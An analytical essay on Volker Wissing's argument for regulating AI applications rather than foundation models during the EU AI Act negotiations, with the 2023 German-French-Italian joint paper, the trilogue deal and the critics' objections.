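# Volker Wissing's case for light AI regulation in Europe, and his critics

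## The dispute over foundation models and Wissing's part in it

Volker Wissing, born in 1970, is a German lawyer and former judge who served as minister for digital affairs and transport from December 2021 to May 2025, under Chancellor Olaf Scholz. For most of that time he belonged to the Free Democratic Party (FDP), a pro-business liberal party that governed with the Social Democrats (SPD) and the Greens. When the FDP left the coalition in November 2024, he quit the party, stayed in the cabinet and also became justice minister.

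Wissing's main intervention in AI policy came in 2023 and early 2024, while the European Union was finishing the AI Act, its general law on artificial intelligence. He wanted the law to regulate uses of AI and leave the underlying models largely alone, because he feared that developers would otherwise move abroad. Germany, France and Italy took much the same position in a joint paper of November 2023. Researchers, civil-society groups and members of the European Parliament objected that this would leave serious risks uncovered. Some also suspected the governments of shielding two developers of large language models, Aleph Alpha in Heidelberg and Mistral AI, a Paris start-up founded in 2023.

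### The AI Act before and after ChatGPT

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021. According to the German Federal Ministry for Economic Affairs and Climate Action (2024), the Act imposes stricter obligations on AI systems that pose greater risks. It bans a few practices, including social scoring, in which an AI system rates people by their conduct. High-risk systems, such as those that sort job applicants or assess borrowers, must meet strict technical and organisational requirements. Low-risk applications have only some transparency and information duties. A company's obligations therefore depend primarily on what its product is for.

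Developers of foundation models cannot easily answer that question. A foundation model is a large AI model, trained on broad data, that other companies can adapt to many uses. The same model may be used in a homework helper and in a hiring tool, and its developer may not know about either. The success of ChatGPT, a general-purpose system that runs on OpenAI's models, drew attention to the gap and disrupted the negotiations, as the Brussels news outlet Euractiv reported in *France, Germany, Italy push for 'mandatory self-regulation' for foundation models* (2023).

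The timing made matters worse. The Council, which represents the member states' governments, had fixed its position on 6 December 2022, less than a week after ChatGPT's release. The Parliament voted on 14 June 2023, after half a year of public excitement. The Council's text dealt with general-purpose AI systems, meaning the products that businesses and users work with, while the Parliament's text extended to the underlying models. The Council and Parliament took these positions into the trilogue, the closed negotiation in which they and the Commission settle the wording of a law.

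### What the Parliament and the Spanish presidency wanted

The Parliament had written a separate provision, Article 28b, for foundation models. Before releasing a model, every provider would have to assess what harm the model might do to people's health, safety or fundamental rights, reduce those risks, and enter the model in an EU database, according to JD Supra's *One Step Closer to a European Law Regulating Artificial Intelligence*. Providers of generative systems would have further duties, such as disclosing that AI had produced the content. The law firm Sidley pointed out in *European Parliament Adopts AI Act Compromise Text Covering Foundation and Generative AI* (2023) that the Parliament did not class foundation models as high-risk by default, so the Act's heaviest obligations would not automatically apply to them.

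Spain held the rotating presidency of the Council in the second half of 2023 and had to find a compromise. It outlined one on 17 October in a preparatory note, the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023). The plan began with transparency duties for all foundation models. Before releasing a model, a provider would document it and its training, evaluate it with standard tests, and record the results of internal red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. After release, the provider would give information to the companies building on the model and let them run their own tests.

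Providers of "very capable" models would have to do more. The note defined these as models whose abilities go beyond the state of the art and may not yet be fully understood. Outside testers, vetted by a new AI Office, would test them regularly. Providers would need a system for assessing and reducing risks, including systemic ones such as threats to public health or mass disinformation. Independent auditors would check compliance with the transparency duties. Models would be classified by the amount of computation used to train them, counted in floating-point operations (FLOPs). The note gave no figure, but tied the threshold to the strongest models expected in 2024 and 2025. A provider could argue that its model should not be classified as very capable despite exceeding the threshold, and the Office could in exceptional cases include a model that fell below it.

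A further set of duties applied to general-purpose systems in very wide use, with provisional thresholds of 10,000 business users or 45 million end users. The European AI Forum's *Regulation of Foundation Models / General Purpose AI in the EU AI Act* (2023), a statement the industry group issued with Aleph Alpha and two other companies, described the plan as having three tiers. Stanford CRFM (2023), a research centre for foundation models at the university, described two, presumably because only two of the tiers apply to models as such.

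The Spanish plan briefly looked likely to succeed. After the trilogue meeting of 24 October, an agreement on tiers seemed close, and the Parliament gave up its demand for uniform rules on all foundation models, according to Taylor Wessing's *AI Act at risk* (2023). The stricter duties would have fallen mainly on the leading providers, most of them from outside Europe. The presidency followed up with a draft on 5 November. Five days later, Euractiv reported that the entire law was in danger because France, supported by Germany and Italy, opposed any regulation of foundation models.

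### The joint paper, point by point

On 18 November the governments of Italy, France and Germany circulated their alternative, *An innovation-friendly approach based on European values for the AI Act* (2023). The document, about two pages long, was a non-paper, the Brussels term for an informal position paper that governments circulate during negotiations. The governments endorsed the AI Act as a whole and thanked the Spanish presidency for its efforts. They based their position on the principle that the Act regulates the application of AI and not the technology as such, because the risks lie in the application. They accepted that the law could cover general-purpose systems. For foundation models, they opposed "un-tested norms" and asked for "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct" in the meantime. They also explicitly rejected a two-tier approach.

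The codes of conduct could follow the principles that the G7, the group of seven large industrial democracies, was drawing up in its Hiroshima process. They could also follow Article 69 of the draft Act, which dealt with voluntary codes. The governments expected such codes to secure transparency along the value chain and to protect foundation models against abuse.

The self-regulation was "mandatory" only in that developers would have to publish a model card for each foundation model, with the information needed to understand how the model works, what it can do and what its limits are. The governments listed as examples the number of parameters, the intended use, potential limitations, the results of studies on bias, and red-teaming for security. Developers' own best practices would set the standard for the cards. The paper does not oblige developers to reduce the risks their model cards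 describe, whereas the Parliament had asked for mitigation, as had the Spanish presidency for providers of very capable models.

Under the joint paper, an AI governance body would be responsible for supervision. It "could" help write guidelines and "could" check how developers applied the model cards. Companies would get an easy way to report a developer that broke the code, and the authority should publish suspected violations where this served transparency. The Spanish plan had given its AI Office more powers, including the power to demand documents, to investigate and, as a last resort, to suspend a model. It also allowed complaints from citizens, which the joint paper does not mention.

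At first there would be no penalties. After an observation period of unspecified length, a sanction system "could" follow, but only if developers had repeatedly breached the transparency requirements, others had observed and reported the breaches, and the developers had not corrected them. An analysis and impact assessment would also have to come first. Breaches of the code's security provisions are not among the conditions. The paper ends by citing European technical standards as a way to adapt the rules later.

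The three positions were closer on transparency than the tone of the debate suggested. Stanford CRFM compared them on 1 December, found that disclosure was the core all three shared, and built a compromise proposal on it. The positions differed mainly on additional duties for the strongest models and on enforcement.

The reaction in the Parliament was still angry. "This is a declaration of war," one of its officials told Euractiv. A few days before the paper appeared, Brando Benifei, an Italian Social Democrat and one of the two members steering the law through the Parliament, had said he could imagine breaking the deadlock by leaving foundation models to later implementing acts, but did not want that outcome, as quoted in Agence Europe's *Interinstitutional negotiations on AI*.

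### How much of the German position was Wissing's

The German Federal Ministry for Economic Affairs and Climate Action, under the Green vice-chancellor Robert Habeck, formally shared the lead in the negotiations with the justice ministry, under Marco Buschmann. Press reports nevertheless often treated Wissing, the digital minister, as speaking for the German government on AI. Buschmann, like Wissing, was an FDP politician, so the party had a role in the negotiations regardless of what Wissing's ministry did.

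The joint paper also began with Habeck. On 30 October 2023 he met his colleagues Adolfo Urso of Italy and Bruno Le Maire of France in Rome for a meeting on industrial cooperation. The Italian Embassy in Paris published the meeting's joint press release as *Italy, Germany and France agree on strengthening their cooperation on Artificial Intelligence*. At the meeting, the three called for an "innovation-friendly" AI law, as AFP reported in *Italy, France, Germany back 'innovation-friendly' approach to AI* (2023). The joint paper followed less than three weeks later.

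The best evidence of how the ministries divided the work comes from a meeting of the German parliament's digital committee on 13 December 2023, recorded in the Bundestag's *Protokollauszug der 54. Sitzung* (2023). Reinhard Brandl, of the opposition CDU/CSU, asked which ministry had produced the paper. Franziska Brantner, Habeck's parliamentary state secretary, said it originated at the economy ministers' meeting in Rome and that a joint process within the government followed. Klaus Meyer-Cabri, a department head in the justice ministry, added that no single ministry had written it and called it "the paper of the federal government".

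Wissing appeared before the same committee that afternoon. Brandl told him bluntly that the committee had just discussed the AI Act with the economy and justice ministries, and that Wissing, the digital minister, had played no role in it. Brandl said he liked the views Wissing had expressed in the press very much, but did not have the impression that they had entered the negotiations.

Wissing replied that this was a particularly unsuitable example and that he and his ministry had played an important part. He said he had represented the government at the G7 and the G20, and had personally proposed that the G7's digital ministers draw up a code of conduct for AI developers, partly to prepare for the deliberations on the AI Act. He added that Germany had presented a clear, united position at the Council of telecommunications ministers the week before.

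The opposition politician stood to gain from showing that Wissing was irrelevant, and Wissing had reason to deny it. But part of Wissing's answer can be checked against the joint paper, which names the G7 principles as a basis for its codes of conduct. If he did propose the G7 code, as he told the committee, then one element of the paper came from him. The officials from the lead ministries did not distance themselves from him either. When Barbara Benkstein, of the far-right AfD, reminded them of his remark that a failure of the AI Act would be less dramatic than a bad Act, Brantner answered that he was absolutely right to insist on a good result, and Meyer-Cabri said that Wissing had set out this direction for the whole government.

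But he came to the subject late. In a Bundestag motion, the CDU/CSU dated his public warnings against an AI Act built mainly on prohibitions to January 2023, after the Council had adopted its position. It also blamed Germany's lack of influence in Brussels on disagreement among the ministries. All this suggests that Wissing was the most prominent German advocate of the position and contributed an idea to it, while Habeck's and Buschmann's ministries conducted the negotiations. It would be wrong to treat the joint paper as his work.

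### From the December deal to the February vote

The negotiators reached a provisional deal on 8 December 2023, after more than 37 hours of talks. It contained the two tiers that the joint paper had rejected, with codes of practice to spell out developers' duties. Brandl concluded in the committee that most of the paper had not made it into the deal. Brantner disagreed and pointed to how far the deal was from the original positions of Parliament and Council. On 13 December, Wissing declined to judge the deal because he did not yet have the text. He told the committee that he would engage with it constructively but not uncritically.

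In January this reserve turned into resistance. The Berlin news service Table.Media reported on 12 January in *AI Act* (2024) that the FDP's members of the European Parliament rejected the compromise and that Germany's vote was undecided. The delay made even part of the industry uneasy. On 26 January the KI Bundesverband (2024), the German association of AI companies, noted the government's hesitation "with some astonishment". It also criticized the law, especially its definition of AI, but asked whether the law's failure might do more damage, since the coming European elections and the formation of a new Commission could leave companies in uncertainty for months.

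By 29 January the Chancellery had stepped in, according to Table.Media's *AI Act could fail in the Council* (2024). The SPD and the Greens supported the compromise, while the FDP, and Wissing's ministry in particular, resisted it. A day later Wissing gave way, and the two lead ministries announced that Germany would vote yes. Table.Media reported that his retreat had made a joint German position possible, which indicates that at this stage he could hold up the vote even though he did not run the file.

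Wissing called the result "an acceptable compromise". He said he had achieved improvements for small and medium-sized businesses, but Ersen, Rinke and Chambers (2024) noted in *Germany to approve EU's planned AI act* that he gave no details. It is unclear which improvements he meant. A source told Agence Europe that few last-minute changes went into the text (*AI Act, Member States give green light to political agreement*). The rules on regulatory sandboxes, supervised settings in which companies can try out new products, helped smaller firms and came from Germany, but Brantner had already counted them among the gains in December. Perhaps the concession concerned how the Act would be applied. Bloomberg's *Germany to Back EU AI Act as Digital Ministry Drops Opposition* (2024) quotes a statement in which Wissing said that he had "campaigned until the very end" for more innovation-friendly rules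 and promised to use the greatest possible leeway in applying the Act to avoid double regulation.

Mangin judged in *Artificial intelligence* that the German decision removed most of the danger that the member states would block the law. France had also held out. Agence Europe reported that it followed Germany after securing a regular update of the threshold for systemic risk and a mention of business secrecy in one of the recitals. On 2 February 2024, the German Federal Ministry for Economic Affairs and Climate Action announced that the member states' ambassadors had unanimously approved the AI Act that day. Parsa Marvi and Armand Zorn, who handled the file for the SPD in the Bundestag, said in *„Ja“ zum europäischen AI Act* that they were relieved the government now stood united behind the law. The law entered into force in August 2024.

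## Wissing's case for leaving AI firms room to grow

Wissing set out his views on AI regulation in interviews, speeches and committee hearings, mostly between November 2023 and January 2025. His reasoning changed little until the AI Act became law. He feared that developers would move abroad, worried about dependence on foreign technology, and doubted that fixed rules could keep up with AI.

### The argument step by step

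Wissing's first argument was about competitiveness. "We need AI to stay competitive," he said in a podcast by Bitkom, the German digital industry association, announced in *Digitalminister Wissing* (2023) on 1 December. He therefore thought Germany had to master the technology and could not just import it. He compared AI with medicines during the pandemic, when supply chains failed and countries discovered how dependent they were. His argument combines a claim about using AI with one about producing it, and he tended to move from the first to the second without a separate argument.

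In *AI is the Key to European Competitiveness*, an article from January 2025, Wissing warned that foreign AI systems might transfer business secrets and personal data to countries where competitors or governments could analyse them. He argued that Europe should use only systems from countries that share its values, especially in critical sectors, and should not depend on big foreign companies, even those from friendly states. He denied that this was protectionism, and he did not think Europe could make everything itself. In a 2024 interview with the journalist Falk Steiner for the computer magazine c't, he said that complete sovereignty was impossible in a world based on the division of labour (Steiner, in *Volker Wissing*).

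In almost everything he said about AI regulation, Wissing argued that strict rules drive developers away. At the government's digital summit in Jena, on 20 and 21 November 2023, he warned Europe against signalling that it wanted to be the most strictly regulated market. He said AI would then migrate to parts of the world with different or lower standards, according to Aussiedlerbote's *Wissing warns Europe against too much AI regulation*, a repost of an n-tv report. This made the argument moral as well as economic, because Europe would lose its say in how developers build AI if they left.

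He repeated the point before a meeting of EU digital ministers in Brussels on 5 December. Aussiedlerbote's *Wissing on the regulation of AI*, which reproduces remarks published by stern, quotes him as saying that a mistake in regulation could mean "that technology bypasses Europe". He therefore wanted precision and international coordination to come before speed. In the c't interview, after the Act had passed but before it took effect, he said that creative minds would look for other locations if the state slowed them down.

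He did not name a company that had left or was planning to in any of these statements. A developer who moves to California would also escape the AI Act only by giving up European customers, because the Act applies to anyone who puts an AI system or model on the European market, wherever they are based. Wissing's warning could still be right if founders choose a location by its reputation, or if foreign companies withhold products from Europe, but he offered little evidence for this.

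His argument about the pace of change is stronger. On 13 December 2023, he told the Bundestag's digital committee that he was very worried that nobody could really judge the reach of a regulation that covered the technology. He said AI might develop so quickly that Europe would soon "wake up" with rules that did not fit, and development could then move away (Bundestag). Ill-fitting rules would be a problem however strict they were, even for a government that did not care about competitiveness.

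Wissing therefore preferred to regulate uses of AI. In a Reuters report published by Euronews as *EU AI Act* (2023) on 19 November, he said it was necessary to "regulate the applications and not the technology" to compete with the best in the world. In Jena he said, for example, that the law should treat AI in critical infrastructure differently from AI on a telephone hotline. He wanted both treated differently from facial recognition or discrimination by physical features, for which he spoke of bans.

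### Safety by international agreement

Wissing relied on the Hiroshima code of conduct to address the risks of the technology itself. The G7 countries and the EU agreed the code in 2023 for organisations developing advanced AI. As he summarised it in his 2025 article, developers should build AI in line with democratic values, and nobody should use it to harm democracies, manipulate people or support terrorism. Companies commit to the code voluntarily. More than 50 states and regions had endorsed it by then, and the G7 was working with the OECD, a group of mostly wealthy market economies, to get the standards applied.

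In the December hearing he gave two reasons for preferring this route: a common code creates the same conditions for developers everywhere, and the safety risks of AI can be controlled well only globally, "not only at European or even national level". The second reason is plausible for a model that anyone can reach over the internet. But the G7 is a group of allies. In the Bundestag's *Protokollauszug der 49. Sitzung* (2023), the record of a committee meeting on 15 November, Wissing's parliamentary state secretary Daniela Kluckert said it was all the more important to talk to strong AI countries such as China as well. A voluntary code also leaves open what happens when a developer declines to follow it. If safety needs worldwide rules, Hiroshima was at most a start, and Wissing did not explain why Europe should hold back its own rules for models in the meantime.

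The same meeting discussed the AI Safety Summit that Britain had hosted on 1 and 2 November, which focused on the most serious risks of advanced AI. Wissing attended the summit, and his ministry pressed for more attention to AI's opportunities. Benjamin Brake, head of the ministry's digital policy department, reported that the ministers had held a session on opportunities, in which Germany stressed health care. He conceded that the summit had still been mostly about risks.

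### The regulation he supported

Wissing still wanted AI to be regulated. Tagesspiegel (2023) reported on 16 April, seven months before the joint paper, that he was calling for AI rules at European level. In the Bitkom podcast he said he wanted no race to regulate, "but also no race to deregulate". In December he told the committee that AI had to be regulated, but cleverly.

Once the Act was in force, he turned to how governments would apply it. He told the news agency dpa in 2024 that he would have liked a more innovation-friendly law, but that a compromise was better than no regulation. His complaint was now mainly about legal uncertainty and paperwork. He said start-ups wanted to develop technology, not employ lawyers, and that developers would avoid Europe if they could never tell whether they were complying with the law. He asked for lean supervision by existing authorities (Aussiedlerbote's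 *Wissing*, a repost of the dpa interview). He had told c't that the job should go to the Federal Network Agency, which regulates telecoms and energy networks.

By January 2025, when he opened an AI centre in Berlin, he was calling it an advantage for Europe to have the AI Act already. He said that trustworthy AI could not develop otherwise and that he was certain of worldwide demand for it (heise online's *Mission trust*). In the article he published the same month, he still warned that overregulation drives innovation abroad, and he asked for the Act to be applied proportionately and for as much freedom as possible in regulatory sandboxes. Regulation could attract customers if it is good and put off founders if it is heavy, but he never said which effect he expected to be larger under the Act as it stood.

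The centre belonged to Mission KI, his ministry's programme for trustworthy AI. When he described the programme to the committee in December 2023, it was still being set up, with sites planned in Berlin and Kaiserslautern. It was meant to connect data collections across industries, support AI innovation and develop test standards for a voluntary quality label. The label became a "minimum standard" for applications below the Act's high-risk threshold. The ministry presented it at its 2024 digital summit and then wanted to try it out on products already in use. The standard was based on ethics guidelines by the European Commission's expert group on AI. Wissing hoped that users would trust certified products more, so that companies would gain from applying the standard. That may well help a small firm selling, say, scheduling software, but the standard does nothing about foundation models because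 it covers applications.

### The banking crisis as a warning

In the c't interview, Wissing said the state had to be able to understand what was going on in AI, and he pointed to the financial crisis. He recalled people arguing that the state need not intervene because competition would make banks regulate themselves. The result, he said, was a system in which nobody had to take responsibility. Almost everything had a triple-A rating, the highest a security can get, so people believed there was no risk. Markets had grown far faster than the authorities that were supposed to control them.

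Wissing said he did not fear the same with AI, but that the state had to learn from that time. He said it should take part in the technology itself, build up oversight and set up a certification system. One big difference from the banks, in his view, was that this time the state was also a user.

The example is hard to reconcile with his support for the joint paper. In Jena he had called the agreement on self-regulation for foundation models a "great success". It relied on model cards that developers would write themselves, with no penalties at first. Model cards differ from triple-A ratings, but both are assurances that outsiders find hard to check. Wissing could answer that the joint paper did provide for a supervisory body and that binding law would still have covered dangerous uses, so developers would never have been left to themselves as the banks were. That answer has some force, but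 it works only if the supervisors can see inside the models, and the joint paper gave them few powers to do so.

The comparison also weakens his point about speed. He told the committee that rapid change was a reason to hold back on regulating the technology, but in his account of the crisis it was the reason the state should have built up supervision sooner. Both can be true, since an authority can gather knowledge and test models long before anyone writes detailed standards. But that supports early public oversight of models, which is closer to what the Spanish presidency wanted than to the joint paper.

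### What the 330 billion euros measure

Wissing wrote in 2025 that AI could add €330 billion to Germany's economy within a decade, and he took the estimate from a study he attributed to the German Economic Institute. The FDP member Maximilian Funke-Kaiser had cited the same figure in the December 2023 hearing but credited it to a different institute, the DIW. Wissing accepted the figure and warned that if companies failed to use AI, they could lose so much competitiveness that the economy would suffer a setback.

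The €330 billion figure comes from *Der digitale Faktor*, a study Google commissioned from IW Consult, the German Economic Institute's consulting arm. The figure is what generative AI could add to gross value added, roughly the value of output minus the goods and services used up in making it. One condition is that at least half of all companies use the technology. Funke-Kaiser mentioned this condition, but Wissing left it out of his article. Basic Thinking (2023), a German technology blog, covered the study that September and also highlighted its finding that employees could save up to 100 hours of work a year.

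The researchers started from work by the bank Goldman Sachs on which kinds of task generative AI could automate. The consultancy Public First then produced new estimates of how much labour productivity might rise, according to IW Consult. The resulting figure is an estimate of potential. Google also cites it in *Künstliche Intelligenz*, a policy paper promoting wider use of AI in Germany. Wissing's readers might have liked to know who paid for the estimate, though Google's interest does not make it wrong.

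More importantly, the figure depends on how many German companies use AI and how much working time this saves them. A machine builder in Swabia that writes its manuals with an American model adds as much to the figure as one that uses a German model. So the estimate supports Wissing's claim that companies need AI, but gives little support to his claims that Europe must produce it and that lighter duties for model developers would help.

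Some duties on developers might even speed up adoption. Franziska Brantner of the economy ministry told the committee in the same December meeting that transparency requirements mattered especially for smaller firms. A smaller firm that builds a high-risk product on someone else's model may be liable for that product, and it needs information about the model to develop the product at all.

AI use by half of all companies was also a long way off. In January 2025 the Irish minister Dara Calleary said that 8 percent of small and medium-sized European firms used AI. Wissing told the committee that his "great worry" was that medium-sized businesses would not recognise the importance of AI quickly enough. Mission KI was his answer to this problem, and a better one than lighter rules for foundation models.

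### Rules, capital and the case of Aleph Alpha

Wissing's claim about production depends instead on whether regulation is what holds European developers back. He found support in the 2024 report on European competitiveness that Mario Draghi, the former president of the European Central Bank, wrote for the Commission, and called it a vital wake-up call. Calleary concluded from the report that Europe should stop trying to restrain AI and work out how to benefit from it.

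Others emphasize different obstacles. Wissing's and Calleary's articles both appeared in The European Files' *Promoting excellence in the field of AI will strengthen Europe's potential* (2025), whose editorial praised the AI Act and listed access to capital and a shortage of digital skills among the main obstacles. Constanze Buchheim, a start-up investor and member of Germany's Monopolies Commission, which advises the government on competition, argued that AI requires massive resources and favours the biggest companies. She said American and Chinese technology companies have the money, while Europe's economy is fragmented and relies largely on the American and Chinese economies (University of Göttingen's *Summary of the Conference on AI and Market Regulation*). Draghi also complained of fragmented markets and scarce risk capital, so the two diagnoses overlap.

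The order of events supports Buchheim. In the committee meeting of 15 November 2023, the opposition politician Reinhard Brandl said that 73 percent of large AI models were in the United States and 15 percent came from China. Europe had fallen behind before the AI Act imposed any duties, so the Act cannot have caused the gap, though older European laws, such as those on data protection, may have contributed.

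Regulation could still make the funding gap harder to close. Jonas Andrulis, the founder of Aleph Alpha, told the Bundestag in a written statement that customers were raising the expected rules in contract negotiations, which increased his costs considerably before the Act had any effect. He called this a heavy burden for European companies, whose funding was several orders of magnitude smaller. His statement is the best support for Wissing's position from a company directly affected, even allowing for the company's interest in the matter. But in Andrulis's account, the burden is heavy because these companies have less funding, and a well-funded competitor would hardly notice the same costs.

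Aleph Alpha's next move supports the same conclusion. In September 2024, Andrulis told Bloomberg that having a European language model was no longer a sufficient business model, and the company shifted its focus to software that helps businesses and public authorities use AI. The Act had been in force for a month, and its duties for general-purpose models would not apply until August 2025. Expected costs may have contributed to the decision, but Andrulis gave a commercial reason. The company has remained interested in the law, and on 31 July 2026 Aleph Alpha GmbH registered with the Bundestag that it was lobbying for practical, uniform and unbureaucratic application of the AI Act and for the interests of providers based in Germany (Lobbyregister's *praxisnahe und bürokratiearme Umsetzung der Europäischen Datenschutzgrundverordnung* (2026)).

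Wissing did not mention Aleph Alpha in any of the statements discussed here; others linked his position to the company. He also did not favour large subsidies for particular industries. "We don't need billion-euro funds for selected sectors," he said in December 2024 in Table.Media's *Wissing* (2024), and he called innovation-friendly regulation the decisive factor. Seven weeks later, at the opening in Berlin, he said Europe had the research and the talent but conceded that it still lacked some of the money.

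### Wildberger and the Digital Omnibus

Since leaving office in May 2025, Wissing seems to have taken little part in the debate on AI. He has been in the news for other reasons, including that he might head the synod, or parliament, of Germany's Protestant Church, according to Unternehmen-Heute's *Bericht*.

His successor, Karsten Wildberger of the CDU, took up the argument within weeks. Table.Media reported that on 27 May he called for companies to have more time to implement the AI Act and described some of its provisions as already outdated. The Act was less than a year old, and his criticism echoed Wissing's warning about fast-moving technology. Wildberger's ministry later asked for a one-year delay, lighter duties for smaller companies and the removal of the Act's fundamental rights impact assessment, according to MLex's *German digital ministry asks for significant softening, delays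 of EU AI Act*. Yet the minister himself said that removing hurdles must not encroach on fundamental rights (heise online's *Federal Digital Minister*).

Wildberger was blunter than Wissing about regulating models. He said on television that rules that reach into the development phase and prevent a product from ever existing were "impossible", as quoted in osna.fm's *German Minister Calls for Tech Freedom, Warning Against Premature AI Regulation*. But he also paid more attention to resources. In osna.fm's *Wildberger Calls for Self-Sustained European AI Powerhouse Model*, he backed a European frontier model, one that can compete with the most capable in the world, and did not rule out public help with the computing power as a matter of national security. He wanted the project to support itself eventually, but by leaving room for public help he conceded that lighter rules alone will not produce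 such a model.

The ministry hoped that the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital law, would bring legal relief. BMDS's *The Digital Omnibus*, which announced a discussion of the package, presented it as a chance to cut red tape and repeated the familiar warning that overregulation could stifle innovation. The part on AI took effect on 27 July 2026 and postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028, as The National Law Review reported that month in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. The postponed duties are mostly rules on uses, the kind of regulation Wissing had said Europe should have. The duties for developers of general-purpose models, which he had resisted, had by then applied for almost a year.

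## Whether to regulate the models or only their uses

Wissing and the three governments assumed that the risks of AI lie in its applications. Critics attacked that assumption in letters and statements, most published within ten days of the joint paper. They argued that some dangers begin in the model itself, that only the developer can deal with these, and that developers would not do so under a code without penalties.

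### Faults that begin in the model

Sandra Wachter, who teaches technology and regulation at Oxford, explained the objection by comparing foundation models to a mountain spring. If there is lead in the water, a government can make every household install a filter, or it can remove the lead at the spring. At a Science Media Center Germany press briefing on 7 December 2023, she said lawmakers had to do both, but that the source mattered far more because a fault in a foundation model spreads to every application built on it. Developers often said their models had too many uses for anyone to foresee the risks. Wachter found this a strange defence, since it would make the models a high-risk technology by definition.

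The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on large-scale risks from technology, gave examples of risks from the models themselves in its statement *Protect the EU AI Act*. Biased training data makes discriminatory answers more likely, whatever the maker of the final product does. A model may also tell people how to write malware, build weapons or spread a pathogen.

The misuse example supports the case for regulating models better than the bias example does. Whether a bias does harm depends on the use, and the institute accepted that product makers have to manage the risks of their own products. Misuse is harder to fit into a law about applications, because rules on hiring and credit scoring don't cover someone who asks a general chatbot for help with a virus. But the institute offered no evidence of how much help the models of 2023 could give.

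### What only the developer knows

In a letter on 28 November, AI experts warned the German government that an AI Act weakened by dropping foundation models would be "a historic failure" (quoted in Bareis, 2023, *BigTech's Efforts to Derail the AI Act*). An undated article in the Dutch trade magazine Computable described what is very probably the same letter. It named Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, both winners of the Turing Award, computing's best-known prize, as part of the group behind it.

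The scientists argued that only a model's providers know its training data, the design of its safeguards and its likely weak points, so only they can deal with its risks thoroughly. This argument is stronger for a model that customers can use only through the developer's servers than for one that anyone can download. Outsiders can test and retrain a downloaded model, although they may still not know what data it was trained on.

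Wachter made a similar point about red-teaming, comparing it to questioning a house's doorman when one wants to search the rooms. A tester can ask for bomb-making instructions and learn something from the answer, but cannot examine the model systematically. She and Philipp Hacker, a law professor at the European University Viadrina, wanted independent researchers to have the kind of access to models that EU law already gives them to large online platforms. Model cards would not have provided such access, and the Future of Life Institute pointed out that they were already common in the industry.

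Authors had a more immediate reason to want information from developers. Netzwerk Autorenrechte addressed its *Offener Brief zur Haltung Deutschlands zur geplanten KI-Grundverordnung*, dated 21 November 2023, to Scholz, Habeck and Wissing on behalf of 16,500 authors and translators. The network complained that developers had built generative AI from authors' works without their agreement and without informing them, and that the joint paper undermined the planned disclosure duties.

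On 26 January 2024 the Copyright Initiative, an alliance of 44 associations with more than 140,000 members, asked the government to approve the compromise. Press, publishing, film and music associations joined the appeal. "Appropriate remuneration requires transparency," they wrote, and called the compromise the "absolute minimum level of protection". A novelist who does not know which developer copied her book cannot ask for a fee. Rules on uses come too late to prevent this, because the copying happens before any application exists. This is one of the strongest arguments for duties on model developers, and it does not depend on predictions about dangerous AI. The joint paper's examples of model-card contents did not include training data.

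### The bill for smaller firms

Wissing presented light regulation as good for business, but the scientists who wrote to the government argued that exempting the models would hinder innovation. According to Computable, they worried most about small and medium-sized companies that build products on other companies' models, because these companies cannot afford the liability and compliance costs that an unsafe model might bring. Bareis went further and wrote that the joint paper shifted "all compliance and liability costs" downstream. That overstates it, since developers would have had to publish model cards, but most of the legal duties would have fallen on the downstream firms.

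The Centre for Future Generations' *Europe's imperative to shape a safe AI future* called it a paradox that, as a result, the few companies able to build the riskiest systems would be the least regulated. Wil van der Aalst, a professor in Aachen and chief scientist at the software company Celonis, feared that one model might dominate the market as Google dominates search. He compared foundation models to the base of a pizza and wanted rules that gave everyone at least a level playing field.

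Some business groups agreed with part of this. The DIHK, the umbrella body of Germany's chambers of industry and commerce, wanted a moderate approach that neither released model developers from responsibility nor overregulated them. It added that the G7 code, which Wissing had relied on for safety, should not replace important transparency requirements, and that these had to apply to foundation models too.

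The public also seemed to favour developer liability. Davies reported in *The new EU AI Act is under threat from lobbyists* that more than 80 percent of 1,000 respondents in France, Germany, Italy and Spain wanted the companies that create models to be liable for damage. YouGov ran the poll for Control AI, a group campaigning on the issue, and a poll cannot settle where liability works best.

### Codes without penalties

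The AI4People Institute's *Urging the Approval of the EU AI Act*, a letter of 26 November 2023 to Emmanuel Macron, Giorgia Meloni and Olaf Scholz, focused on self-regulation. The philosopher Luciano Floridi and the institute's president, Michelangelo Baracchi Bonvicini, signed it. Their co-signatories included the AI researchers Virginia Dignum and Raja Chatila, the Oxford ethicist Mariarosaria Taddeo and a director at the consultancy Deloitte.

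Critics argued that companies might put profits before public safety and that nobody knew who would monitor their codes of conduct. A company that spent little on its code would gain an advantage over one that took it seriously. They also predicted that each company or sector would write its own standards. This last objection applies less to the joint paper, because the three governments had pointed to common G7 principles.

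The signatories asked for the AI Act "in its original form", which is confusing because the Commission's original draft had no rules for foundation models. In an accompanying statement, *The AI Act and the defense of the public good* (2023), the AI4People Institute said it was defending the Parliament's version.

Hacker and the Future of Life Institute both pointed to Twitter, later renamed X, which had left the EU's voluntary code against disinformation. In their joint paper, the three governments called their codes mandatory, so in theory no developer could have left them. But Bareis asked how a rule could be mandatory without any means of enforcing it. The governments did allow for later sanctions, which partly answers this objection.

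Brando Benifei and the Romanian liberal Dragoș Tudorache led the Parliament's negotiations on a text with binding duties for foundation models. Table.Media reported on 21 November that the joint paper had met with rejection there. According to Identity Week, Axel Voss, a German Christian Democrat, objected that the proposal fell short on transparency, cybersecurity and information duties, for which the Act already had well-defined standards. The dispute did not simply follow party lines, since Reinhard Brandl, from the same party family as Voss, liked Wissing's views on the AI Act.

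### The case against model rules

Bitkom, which backed the joint paper, replied that the size of a model does not measure its risk. It added that a model's developer can neither foresee nor fully prevent the effects of applications others build. In June 2023 a group of European executives had similarly complained, in an open letter on the AI Act, that the Parliament would regulate foundation models regardless of their use.

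They had a point that size is an imperfect guide to risk, since a small model trained on dangerous material may do more harm than a large one trained on novels. But a regulator could sort models by their tested abilities instead of their size. A developer also doesn't need to foresee every use in order to test for the obvious ones.

Industry groups also worried about writing rules too early. On 27 November DOT Europe and other technology associations criticized the "diverging and unclear scopes and definitions" in the proposals. Bitkom warned that duties fixed in the law could not keep up with the technology. The Act's history supports this warning, but not the conclusion Wissing drew from it. The Commission's 2021 draft, which concentrated on uses, became outdated first because it did not fit ChatGPT well.

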